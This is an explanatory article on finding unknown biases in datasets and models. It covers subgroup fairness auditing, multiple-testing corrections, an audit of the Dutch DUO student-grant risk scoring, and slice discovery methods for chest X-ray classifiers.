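# Finding unknown biases in large unstructured datasets

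## Testing chosen groups and searching for unknown ones

Bias discovery is the search for systematic differences in a dataset, or in how a model treats it, without specifying beforehand where they might lie. It developed alongside the group audit, an older and simpler practice in which an auditor picks some groups, such as men and women, and compares how a system treats them. Bias discovery is used to find the differences that nobody thought to check in a group audit. It matters most with unstructured data, such as text, images, audio and video, which does not come as a table of labelled columns.

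A bias, in the measurable sense, is a systematic difference in how a dataset represents, or a model treats, inputs that differ in some attribute. The difference may or may not be unfair. A spam filter that blocks more messages written in capital letters is biased in this sense, but few people would want that bias removed. Writers on AI often conflate this meaning with unfairness. Danks and London (2017) complained that "bias" is sometimes a description and sometimes an accusation, and in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* they used an older, neutral sense of the word, a deviation from a standard. The standard may be statistical, such as the true value in a population, or moral.

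The confusion over the word "bias" persists. Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, sorted the abstracts of 6,520 papers by topic and found both a technical conception of bias, focused on how well algorithms perform, and a sociotechnical one, focused on how they affect people. In some of the papers, bias meant a statistical setting to tune rather than a fault. ISO/IEC TR 24027, an international technical report on bias in AI systems, deals with the ambiguity by adding an adjective. It covers sources and treatments of "unwanted bias", according to the AI Standards Hub's summary. A search algorithm can find bias only in the neutral sense, so people have to decide which of the biases it finds are unwanted.

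### What a group audit needs

A group audit requires a list of groups, labels for who belongs to each group, and a bias metric, which is the quantity to compare between groups. This is quick when the data is a table of people. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a model that uses US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The metric is log loss, which is higher when the model gives a lower probability to the correct answer. The average loss over 30,000 people is 0.35, but it is 0.41 for men and 0.22 for women, so the model predicts men's incomes less well. The loss is 0.56 for the 400 people with doctorates. An auditor who compared only men and women would miss this, even though the table includes a column for education.

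The same tool can show bias on one metric and no significant bias on another. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica reported that its false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders marked high-risk, was higher for black defendants than for white ones. Zhang and Neill (2016), in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, used ProPublica's data to compare predicted and observed rates of reoffending, and detected no significant racial bias on that metric.

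With text and images, all of the auditor's requirements become hard to meet. Someone has to think of the groups to test, and for faces most people think only of age, sex and skin colour. *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier* (Li and Xu, 2021) names two attributes that are easy to overlook, hair length and the presence of children in the picture. Both correlate with gender, so either can act as a proxy, or stand-in, for it. Pictures of rooms or landscapes have no customary list of groups to start from.

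Labels are even scarcer. Photographs don't come labelled with attributes such as hair length, so someone has to look through thousands of them to add the labels, and repeat the work for each new attribute and kind of image. If the attribute concerns people, the data holder may not have it or may not be free to share it. This is common with protected attributes, which are characteristics, such as ethnicity or sex, on which discrimination law forbids unequal treatment. For example, the auditors of the Dutch student-grant system had no data on ethnicity. *Mining the Minoria* (Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) describes the worst case, in which the operators of an open-data portal want to warn users about groups its datasets serve badly, but have no group labels and don't know which groups to consider.

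Choosing a metric is also difficult. A court's risk scores are right or wrong about each person, so an auditor can count the mistakes. A billion web pages contain no decisions, so there are no such mistakes to count. An auditor could instead measure how often a group is mentioned, which words appear near its name, or how warm the tone is, and each measure would reveal different biases.

### Blue men and green women

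A grossly biased system can pass a group audit even when the labels are perfect. *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard toy example. People are blue or green and male or female, in four groups of equal size, and the system accepts only blue men and green women.

| Share accepted | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
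| Blue | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Green | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both colours | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who compares men with women in the bottom row finds 50% for each, and one who compares blue with green in the right-hand column finds the same. Yet no blue women or green men get in. The researchers call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour a party. It can happen without bad intent. If engineers set a learning algorithm to equalise error rates by race, by sex and by income, the easiest way to do so may be to concentrate the errors where the three overlap. *Combatting Fairness Gerrymandering with Socially Conscious Algorithms*, an article from the University of Pennsylvania, gives poor black women as the example.

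The remedy in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) is to audit every subgroup definable from a list of protected attributes. The audit multiplies each subgroup's share of the population by the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. The system passes if this product stays below a chosen limit for every subgroup. Blue men make up a quarter of the population and their acceptance rate is 50 percentage points above the overall rate, so their product is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. For men as a whole, the gap and the product are both zero.

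Weighting by size keeps the audit from flagging chance differences in tiny groups, but it can also make the audit miss severe bias against them. A subgroup that makes up 1% of the population can never score above 0.01, even if the system rejects every member, so an audit with a limit of 0.02 would not flag it.

Finding the worst-treated subgroup can also be computationally hard. Kearns and colleagues proved that it is as hard as a learning problem for which no fast and reliable method is known in the worst case. In practice, they train a simple model to predict the system's decisions from the protected attributes alone. If the model succeeds, the people it picks out are a subgroup that the system treats differently. This works well enough to find disparities that are really in the data, but an empty result may just mean that the simple model missed one. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For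 Subgroup Fairness* (2024) later gave an efficient method with guarantees for one variant of the problem, along with proofs that such guarantees do not extend far beyond it.

Gerrymandering also occurs in real data. In a 2018 study, Kearns and colleagues trained classifiers on four datasets, covering crime in US communities, bar examination results, student grades and census incomes. They first equalised false positive rates on each protected attribute separately and then audited the subgroups. On every dataset except the bar examination results, substantial subgroup gaps remained compared with what their own method achieved. They measured these gaps on the same data they had used to train the classifiers, so the results do not show how large the gaps would be for new people.

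Subgroup auditing falls between the group audit and open-ended discovery. An auditor doesn't have to guess that blue women are the group to worry about, but still has to choose colour and sex as the relevant attributes and have both recorded for everyone. The philosopher Kong (2022) raises a different objection in *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, disputing that fairness means equal rates across subgroups, which again separates a measured difference from an injustice.

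### Counting the subgroups

Suppose a table has ten attributes with five possible values each. A subgroup description either fixes each attribute at one of its five values or leaves it open, so there are six options per attribute and 6^10 combinations. One combination leaves every attribute open and describes the whole population, so there are 6^10 − 1 = 60,466,175 subgroup descriptions.

Zhang and Neill count more subgroups because they let a description include several values of an attribute at once, such as "aged under 25 or over 60". An attribute with five values then allows 2^5 − 1 = 31 non-empty choices. Four such attributes give 31^4, or about 900,000 subgroups, and ten give 31^10, or roughly 800 trillion.

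Most of these descriptions fit nobody, because there are 5^10, or nearly 10 million, ways to fix all ten attributes, and a table of 100,000 people can match at most about 1% of them. Many of the others fit only a handful of people, too few to estimate an error rate reliably. If a model errs on 30% of a certain kind of input, a sample of 2,000 such inputs will usually show an error rate within 2 percentage points of the truth, but a sample of 20 can easily be 20 points off. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) gives the same warning about extremely small subgroups, which are often the ones an auditor most wants to know about.

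Text and images have no fixed set of attributes to combine, so even this count is impossible. The candidate groups are all possible subsets of the data, and 100,000 photographs have 2^100,000 subsets.

### Why a search always finds something

If a model misclassifies 1,000 of 10,000 photographs, its accuracy on the subset made up of those 1,000 is zero. No search could find a subset with lower accuracy, but the result is worthless because it only lists the model's errors. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect classifier could be accused of being unfair to the people it misclassified.

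For a difference found by searching to be meaningful, the subset must be a slice, a part of the data whose members share some characteristic. A person must be able to describe that characteristic without already knowing which inputs the model got wrong. The difference must also reappear in held-out data, which the auditor keeps out of the search and uses only for testing. Chung and colleagues add that the slice should be large enough to matter.

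Slice discovery methods are algorithms that look for slices of a dataset on which a model does unusually badly. According to *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024), a known weakness of these methods is that a model that fails on the slice they find often does not fail on the complete slice for the same concept. For example, a search might return forty misclassified photographs that all show snow, but the model may do well on the other two thousand snowy photographs in the dataset. Testing whether the model fails on snow requires collecting all the snowy photographs first and then measuring its performance on them.

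Chance is the other source of worthless finds. A conventional statistical test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no real difference. If an auditor runs 100 independent tests and no real differences exist, the auditor should expect about five false alarms, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. This is the problem of multiple testing. Chung and colleagues calculate that even eight tests give a 34% chance of at least one false alarm.

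The oldest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 100 tests, each difference must pass at the 0.05% level. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 100 × 0.05% = 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. The correction is safe but so strict that, for the 60 million subgroups above, each test would have to pass at a level below one in a billion.

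Sample splitting avoids much of this problem. The auditor divides the data at random, searches one part freely, writes down a few candidate biases, and tests only those on the other part. The correction then has to cover only the candidates, rather than the whole search. For example, if a model errs on 10% of all inputs, one would expect two errors in a slice with 20 members in the held-out part. In a single planned test at the 5% level, five errors would be enough to call the slice unusual. If the slice is one of ten candidates from a search on the other part, the Bonferroni level is 0.5% and it takes seven errors. If the auditor had tested all 60 million subgroups on the same data, it would take fourteen.

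In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) argue that a false flag does less harm than a false certificate of fairness. They therefore limit the expected share of flags that are false, rather than trying to prevent every false flag. In the COMPAS data on 6,781 people, they examined 58 subgroups formed from race, sex and age. They flagged those whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above the average, holding the expected share of false flags at 10%.

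Zhang and Neill searched the COMPAS data for the subgroup whose predicted and observed rates differed most, and compared its score with the best scores from simulated data in which the predictions were correct. The first scan found a bias related to the number of earlier offences. After they corrected the predictions for that, a second scan found a group that they had not seen anyone else mention, women charged with misdemeanours whose COMPAS scores were 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10. The corrected model predicted that 38% of them would reoffend, and 21% did. But the group has only 202 members, and there is no obvious reason for it to include women with scores of 3 and 6 but not 4 and 5, so part of that description probably fits noise. When the researchers held out half of the records in several datasets, the biases they had found were in the same direction in the held-out half but smaller, as one should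 expect of anything selected for being extreme.

Held-out data come from the same source as the data searched, so a test on them will miss any flaw common to both. For example, researchers have trained classifiers to tell which collection a photograph came from, and taken their high accuracy as a sign that the collections differ in content. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) found that such classifiers rely on low-level signals such as image resolution. The difference was real and would have held up on new photographs from the same collections, but it was not a difference in what the photographs show.

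### Searching without columns

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) was an early attempt to search for errors nobody had foreseen. It defines an "unknown unknown" as an input on which a model is confident and wrong. Its example is a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates the two perfectly in training, so the classifier may learn only colour and then label a white dog "cat" with high confidence. Researchers call colour a shortcut feature here because it predicts the label in the data without being what the model is meant to detect. Checking only the model's low-confidence answers would miss this error.

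Their method first sorts the inputs into partitions with similar features and similar model confidence. Because the number of human labels is limited, the algorithm starts by asking a person for the true label of one item from each partition. It then samples mostly from partitions where errors have turned up, occasionally returning to those it has hardly tried. On 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs, with the colours deliberately skewed as in the example, it soon sampled mostly from partitions of white chihuahuas and brown dogs and rarely from those of white cats. The researchers had planted that bias, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a known gap, but it doesn't show how often such gaps occur.

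They also state that the method assumes errors cluster in the feature space and that the features distinguish each cluster from its surroundings. If the features don't, no algorithm does better than picking inputs blindly. Both conditions also apply to later methods.

Later work mostly describes inputs by embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent an input, and similar inputs have embeddings that lie close together. A single number in the list usually means nothing to a reader. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) computes one embedding for a whole dataset and uses cosine similarity to find the closest of 50,000 common words. For a dataset with a bias towards Catholicism, these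 included "spirituality" and "god". The words often made the general theme of a bias obvious, but not always the exact bias.

Clustering groups inputs that are close together. The best-known method, k-means, starts with a chosen number of centre points, assigns every input to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The resulting groups have no names, and it may be hard to describe what their members have in common, which is why Chung and colleagues prefer slices defined by a few plain attributes. Clustering can also miss small groups, because a few dozen unusual records among a hundred thousand seldom get a centre of their own. When Dehghankar and Asudeh tried clustering on their own problem, it failed to pick out the under-represented groups.

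A bias search on unstructured data then comes down to four steps:

1. Represent the data, usually as embeddings, so that a computer can compare inputs.
2. Propose candidates, for instance from clusters in which a model makes many errors.
3. Test each candidate with a bias metric, on data that played no part in the proposal.
4. Give the survivors a meaning: say what the attribute is, why the difference arises and whether anyone should mind.

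Methods differ most in how they propose candidate biases. According to *ConceptScope* (2025), the typical approach trains a model on the data and clusters its failures, while ConceptScope looks for biases directly in the dataset, without training a further model. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a language model reads examples from each cluster and suggests what might matter. Li and Xu search an image generator's embedding space for the direction along which a classifier's predictions change most. They then show people a row of images generated along that direction, such as a face that grows steadily older, and ask them to name what is changing. In this method, people interpret what the search has found, whereas in the usual audit they start by guessing which groups to compare.

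Dehghankar and Asudeh ran their search algorithm on Chicago crime records without group labels. It returned a set of poorly predicted cases that turned out to be mostly on the city's North Side and to involve mostly white people. A person then has to judge whether such cases form a real social group and whether the poor predictions harm that group.

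## Student grants in the Netherlands and an audit without ethnicity data

From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student finance agency DUO used a points system to help choose which students to investigate for grant misuse. Students living away from their parents received a larger grant, and some claimed it while still living at home. The system gave every recipient a risk score based on type of education, age and distance to the parents' address. It had no information on ethnicity, but in 2014 it rated students with a non-European migration background (born outside Europe, or with at least one parent who was) as high-risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin. Researchers later searched the same records for bias without using origin data, then used official statistics to estimate the origins of students in the groups they had found.

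### From a score to a home visit

The points system was simple enough to work out by hand. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, give the formula as R1 × (R2 + R3). R2 is a number of points, from 5 to 120, for the student's combination of age and distance. R3 adds up to 30 points for certain mismatches between the ages in DUO's and the municipality's records. R1 depends on education. It is 1.2 for the lower levels of vocational education (MBO 1-2), 1.1 for the higher levels (MBO 3-4), 1.0 for higher professional education (HBO) and 0.8 for university. A score of 60 or more counted as high-risk. These are some of the scores when R3 is zero:

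| Age and distance to parents | MBO 1-2 | MBO 3-4 | HBO | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 years, 500 metres | 120 | 110 | 100 | 80 |
| 23 years, 3 kilometres | 66 | 61 | 55 | 44 |
| 23 years, 30 kilometres | 18 | 17 | 15 | 12 |

A 23-year-old who lived 3 kilometres from home was therefore high-risk at a vocational school but not at a university.

DUO's caseworkers picked students to visit by hand, going down a list for each region in order of score and following written instructions. In 2014 they selected 2,810 of about 248,650 grant recipients. If DUO concluded that a student did not live at the registered address, it could reclaim the extra money and impose a fine.

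The pattern came to light in 2023, when three Dutch news organisations asked 70 lawyers about their clients in DUO cases and 32 shared information. The student had a migration background in 367 of the 376 court cases (98%) these lawyers had handled, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* (2023). Those cases came only from lawyers who chose to reply, so 98% is not a reliable figure for all accused students. Official data later showed that students with a non-European background made up 79% to 85% of those who lodged objections with DUO in the four years examined.

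The education minister suspended the scoring system in June 2023, and the government apologised in March 2024 for indirect discrimination. That November it decided to reverse the penalties, at a cost of 61 million euros. Of this, 47 million is for repayments to about 10,000 students, or about 4,700 euros each, and 14 million is for administrative costs, according to Erasmus Magazine's *First students to receive compensation for discrimination by DUO* (2025). The minister told parliament in *Studiefinanciering* (Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, 2026) that the decision covers every financial measure that resulted from the risk-based checks between 2012 and June 2023. Advalvas' *Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a state commission on discrimination advised the government to stop all data-driven profiling in public services, citing DUO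 as one example.

The three criteria had been public since 2012. DUO examined its system in 2019, after a separate Dutch scandal over childcare benefits, and concluded that it did not discriminate directly. DUO seems not to have considered indirect discrimination, according to *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), the first report on the system by Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that tests algorithms for bias. The foundation found no sign that parliament, journalists or lawyers had warned DUO about the criteria. But Erasmus Magazine's *DUO receives multiple warnings about ethnic profiling* reported that two lawyers and a student had told DUO they suspected ethnic profiling.

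### Indirect discrimination and proxies

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute, for example by deducting points for being born in Morocco. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule looks neutral but puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Holstege and colleagues cite a Spanish case in which the Court of Justice of the European Union found that pension rules distinguishing between part-time and full-time workers discriminated indirectly against women. Part-time work was a proxy for sex because more than 80% of part-time workers in Spain in 2012 were women.

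Official statistics show how DUO's criteria acted as proxies for origin. The system gave extra points to students in vocational education and to those living close to their parents. In 2014, 63% of students in vocational education at MBO 1-2 level had a non-European background, compared with 13% at universities. The share was over 40% among students living less than a kilometre from their parents and 11% among those living more than 50 kilometres away. Students over 25 were also more likely to have a non-European background, but the system gave them fewer points. This reduced the effect of the other two criteria but did not cancel it out.

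Under European law, a disadvantage of this kind can be lawful if the organisation shows that it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* explains that the European Court of Human Rights requires "very weighty reasons" for differences based on race.

DUO's best argument was that its checks found misuse in 39% of the 2014 cases, compared with only 3.6% in a random sample of 387 students from the same year. But that comparison covers the whole procedure, including the caseworkers' choices, so it provides little evidence about whether each criterion was necessary. When Algorithm Audit tested the criteria separately on random samples from 2014 and 2017, only distance had a consistent relationship with misuse, and only in some of its categories. The evidence for education and age was too weak to support using them. However,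 the samples were small. At the reported rates, they contained only about 14 and 11 students who had misused the grant, so the tests could easily have missed a real effect of education.

The Dutch data protection authority found no objective justification for the distinctions and ruled that DUO had breached EU data protection law, according to DataGuidance, a legal information service. Amnesty International agreed that the system was discriminatory but criticised the authority for not fully applying the legal test. Amnesty also identified socio-economic status as a second ground of discrimination, because the system openly penalised vocational students, who have lower average incomes and worse health than other graduates in the Netherlands. On this view, type of education was a stand-in for origin, but scoring students on it was also wrong in itself.

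### The audit with official origin data

The foundation Algorithm Audit could not measure bias by origin in its first report because it had no data on origin. In May 2024 the national statistics office supplied percentages for groups of students, without identifying individuals. Algorithm Audit published its analysis the same month in *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024). This was an ordinary group audit, because the auditors knew which group they were looking for.

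They followed the 2014 students through each stage of the process. Students with a non-European background made up 22% of grant recipients, 36% of those with a high-risk score and 63% of those whom caseworkers selected for a check. Overall, their chance of selection was 6.2 times that of students of Dutch origin. Even among students with high-risk scores, it was 5.5 times as high. These students were also three times as likely to receive a visit that found no misuse.

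So most of the disparity arose after the scoring. Algorithm Audit found no evidence of prejudice among individual caseworkers, and suggested that their instructions might be part of the cause. For instance, the instructions excluded student houses from visits but listed living with relatives as a reason for one. They also used distance, although it had already raised the score. In 2014, students who shared a postcode with their parents had scores 3.7 times the average but were 8.3 times as likely as average to get a visit.

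Of the students whom DUO found to have misused the grant in 2014, 86% had a non-European background. DUO had checked students with this background far more often than others, so the figure does not show that they misused the grant more often. Algorithm Audit called this a magnifying-glass effect and considered the random samples too small to measure the true rates.

### How the clustering works

Many organisations can't do an audit like this, since European privacy law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity. Algorithm Audit therefore tried a method that does without it, and Holstege and colleagues later refined the method and repeated the analysis. The method is called hierarchical bias-aware clustering, and Misztal-Radecka and Indurkhya introduced it in 2021 to find groups of users whom recommendation systems serve badly. It takes a table of characteristics and a bias metric for each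 person. For DUO, the metric was 1 if the student had a high-risk score and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Put all students in one cluster.
2. Among the clusters it has not yet tried to split, choose the one in which the metric has the highest standard deviation.
3. Divide that cluster in two by grouping students with similar characteristics.
4. Keep the division if both parts are large enough and at least one part has an average metric no lower than that of the original cluster. Otherwise, leave the cluster whole.
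5. Repeat from step 2 until there are no clusters left to try or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

Because the metric is either 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of high-risk students. This is greatest when p is 50%, so the algorithm first splits the clusters where high-risk and other students are most evenly mixed. The split itself is based only on education, age and distance, not on the metric. The hope is that dividing students this way will also separate those with high scores from the rest.

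The condition on averages in step 4 has no effect. A cluster's average is a weighted average of its two parts' averages, so at least one part always equals or exceeds it. In practice, only the minimum size stops the splitting. Holstege and colleagues tried minimums of 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 students and chose the one that gave the largest differences in the metric between clusters relative to the variation within them. They allowed up to 1,000 rounds, enough for the search to reach the size limit.

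To divide the students into clusters, they used k-modes, a version of k-means for categories, which have no meaningful average. They turned the three characteristics into yes-or-no columns, one for each of four types of education, five age bands and eight distance bands. A cluster's centre is the most common answer in each column, and k-modes measures how far a student is from it by counting the columns in which they differ. The method ignores the order of the categories, so a student who lives 1 to 2 kilometres from home is as different from one at 2 to 5 kilometres as from one at 200 kilometres.

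Holstege and colleagues ran the search on 80% of the students and held out the other 20%. They assigned each held-out student to the cluster with the nearest centre, then used a chi-square test to compare the share of high-risk students inside and outside each cluster. This test measures how far the observed counts are from the counts expected if the shares were equal. For example, about 20% of the 42,920 held-out students were high-risk. The cluster with the highest share had 6,914 students, so about 1,360 of them would be expected to be high-risk, but about 3,420 were.

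The original method had no detailed procedure for such a test. Using artificial data with no real differences between groups, Holstege and colleagues confirmed that the test needed both held-out data and the Bonferroni correction to keep the false alarm rate within 5%.

### What the clusters contained

The 2014 analysis covered 214,599 students. Holstege and colleagues left out another 34,050 whose risk was "unknown", for example because DUO did not know how far away their parents lived. The algorithm returned three clusters:

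| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 56,354 | 123,203 | 35,042 |
| High-risk score | 3% | 19% | 50% |
| Non-European background (estimate) | 10% | 17% | 41% |
| Education | All university | Mostly HBO | More often vocational |
| Distance to parents | Typically far | Slightly more often 20-50 km | Closer on average |

Students aged 15 to 18 and 25 to 50 were also over-represented in the third cluster.

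Holstege and colleagues calculated the percentages for migration background from published statistics, not from the search. Four types of education, five age bands and eight distance bands give 160 possible combinations, and all students with the same combination belong to the same cluster. The statistics office had published the share of students with a non-European background for each combination, so each cluster's percentage is a weighted average of those shares.

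The clusters broadly agree with the official data, since the cluster with the most high-risk scores also had the highest share of students with a non-European background. But membership in that cluster is a poor proxy for having such a background. By these estimates, about 14,400 of its members had a non-European background and about 20,700 did not. The other two clusters contained around 26,600 students with a non-European background, nearly two-thirds of all such students.

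The clusters also understate the disparity, because averaging over large clusters hides some of it. If students within each cluster had the same chance of a high-risk score regardless of origin, the figures in the table would imply high-risk scores for about 28% of students with a non-European background and 18% of the others, a ratio of roughly 1.5. The audit with official data found a ratio of 2.0 relative to students of Dutch origin, though the two comparisons do not cover quite the same students.

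The result also depends on the settings. In its first attempt, Algorithm Audit set the minimum cluster size at 25,000 and again got three clusters, with high-risk shares of 3%, 21% and 53%. The cluster with the highest share contained only MBO 3-4 students. The MBO 1-2 students, who had the highest share of non-European backgrounds of any education type and the highest multiplier in the formula, fell outside it. An auditor with only this result would have rightly suspected vocational education but overlooked the students who were most affected.

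### A second year, with a complication

Holstege and colleagues repeated the analysis on data from 2019, when the grant was mainly for vocational students. Among the 38,976 students with a known risk, the algorithm found two clusters. In one, 46% of students were high-risk and an estimated 36% had a non-European background. In the other, these shares were 17% and 14%. Vocational students made up 96% of the first cluster, while the second contained only HBO students over 21. The method thus gives similar results on a second population, but this is not independent evidence of bias, because DUO was still scoring students on the same three criteria.

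For the same year, the audit with official data found that students with a non-European background were slightly less likely than students of Dutch origin to have a high-risk score, with a ratio of 0.9. This differs from the clustering result mainly because the audit counted students with unknown risk as not high-risk, whereas the clustering left them out. These students made up more than a fifth of recipients in 2019. Many non-European migrants, including refugees, were among them because DUO had no address for their parents. Even so, children of non-European migrants had high-risk scores unusually often, and caseworkers selected students with a non-European background for checks 3.6 times as often as those of Dutch origin.

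### How much the search discovered

The differences between the clusters were unsurprising. The score depended almost entirely on education, age and distance, and the algorithm grouped students by those same three characteristics. Any rule that selects some combinations of these characteristics and not others will produce different selection rates in most such clusters, whether or not the rule is fair.

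Holstege and colleagues demonstrated a version of this problem with simulated data in which the true outcome was equally common in every cluster. When they fitted a model to predict that outcome, its predictions still varied between clusters, so an ordinary test often indicated bias. They recommend that users who want to disregard such differences compare the result with what happens after randomly shuffling the true outcomes. This would have been of little use to DUO, because its scoring rule was fixed in advance and it knew the true outcome for only 3,179 students.

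The significance tests therefore add little. All three clusters in the 2014 data differed from the rest at the 0.1% level, including cluster 2, where the gap was only 2 percentage points. With tens of thousands of students, even a trivial difference is statistically significant. The 35-percentage-point gap in cluster 3 is more informative, but it was already implicit in DUO's table of points, which gave high scores to vocational students living near their parents.

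Neither the table nor the clusters showed those students' origins. An auditor who saw a cluster of vocational students living near their parents might have suspected discrimination by social class, age or origin, or might have seen nothing wrong. The connection with origin could be established only with the official statistics. The test was also not blind, because the researchers already knew which group had been at a disadvantage when they examined the clusters.

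The search also used only risk scores as its metric, so it could not detect the larger disparity in the caseworkers' selections. The same algorithm could use selection for a check as the metric instead, but only about 1% of students were selected, and clusters with tens of thousands of members might obscure the disparity.

The case is also about as easy as a search for unknown biases can be. The data was a small structured table with three named columns, all known to affect the score. Nobody had to turn text or images into embeddings, or work out what the members of a cluster had in common. Success on this table is weak evidence that the method would work on a large collection of documents or photographs.

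The method is still useful when an organisation has no data on protected attributes and its scoring rule is too complicated to read. Algorithm Audit offers it as free, open-source software, with a web version for people who don't program. The *Unsupervised bias scan tool* entry in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI describes a version that searches for groups with high error rates instead of high scores.

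Holstege and colleagues describe the tool as a starting point for assessment by human experts and state that it cannot establish prohibited discrimination by itself. A cluster can point to a disadvantage, but the experts must find out whom it affects and whether the organisation had good enough reasons for it.

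## Chest X-rays and patient groups that nobody had labelled

In 2019, researchers found that a classifier for collapsed lung did far worse on patients who had not yet received treatment, a group that the dataset did not label. A radiologist spotted the problem by looking through the classifier's mistakes. Other researchers have since tried to find such groups automatically. The main difficulty has been distinguishing a real group of patients from a collection of unrelated errors.

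### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is visible on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a classifier trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. The radiologist on the team noticed that many of the cases the classifier missed had no drain, and then labelled the test images for drains so that the team could compare the classifier's performance with and without them.

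The AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without one. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected the easier cases.

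A chest drain is a shortcut feature for detecting a collapsed lung, since it usually shows that a doctor has already found one. Cases with a drain are easier to detect, but they are also the ones where a computer's prediction matters least. These patients are usually out of danger, while an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the general problem hidden stratification: a labelled class contains unrecognised subsets, and the average performance conceals poor performance on some of them. A model may do poorly on a subset because of shortcut features, or because the subset is rare, hard to see or badly labelled. For example, a hip X-ray classifier detected 98% of all fractures but only 90% of the subtle ones, though the test set had just 38 of these. In a collection of bone X-rays, the original labels marked only 60% of cases of degenerative joint disease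 as abnormal. The AUC for the disease was 0.76, compared with 0.91 overall.

The team also tried to find the drain problem without a radiologist. They ran k-means on the classifier's internal representations of the collapsed-lung images and compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Only 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. The same procedure barely separated the known subsets of the bone X-rays, however. Someone would also have had to notice the drains in the clusters, which was easier for people who already knew about them.

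Newer models seem to have the same weakness. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested several models trained on images and text together, and all of them detected collapsed lungs better on images with drains. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found a smaller gap in one such model (AUC 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without). But each AUC measures how well a model separates patients with a collapsed lung from those without when all of them have drains or none do, so the model can't use the drain to tell them apart. A model could therefore rely heavily on drains and still show a small gap. The drain labels are also doubtful, because software produced the ones for patients without a collapsed lung, and it missed a drain in three of the five images that the researchers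 inspected.

### How Domino forms slices

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues formed their clusters first and then compared error rates. Domino, a slice discovery method from Stanford University (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), takes the errors into account while it forms the clusters. Its three steps are called embed, slice and describe.

Domino first computes an embedding of each image with a model trained on pictures and text together, which places a picture close to the words that describe it. For everyday photographs, the model is CLIP, trained on 400 million images with accompanying text. For chest X-rays, Domino uses similar models trained for the paper on X-rays and radiologists' reports. Domino then shortens long embeddings to 128 numbers by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the images differ most. This speeds up the next step but discards details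 that vary little across the dataset.

The second step is to fit a mixture model. The model assumes that each image comes from one of 25 slices, and that images in the same slice tend to have similar embeddings, true labels and predictions. Domino looks for the set of slices that makes this quantity as large as possible:

ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) × P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) × P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

Here i stands for an image and j for a slice. The factors are:

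- P(Sⱼ), the share of all images that belong to slice j.
- P(zᵢ | Sⱼ), how typical the image's embedding zᵢ is of the slice. Each slice has a centre and a spread in every direction, and this factor shrinks as the image gets further from the centre.
- P(yᵢ | Sⱼ), the share of the slice that has the same true label as the image.
- P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ), the share of the slice for which the classifier makes the same prediction as for the image.

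The inner sum runs over every slice because nobody knows in advance which slice an image belongs to. Like k-means, Domino alternates between assigning images to slices and updating the slices, but it gives each image a probability for each slice instead of assigning it to just one.

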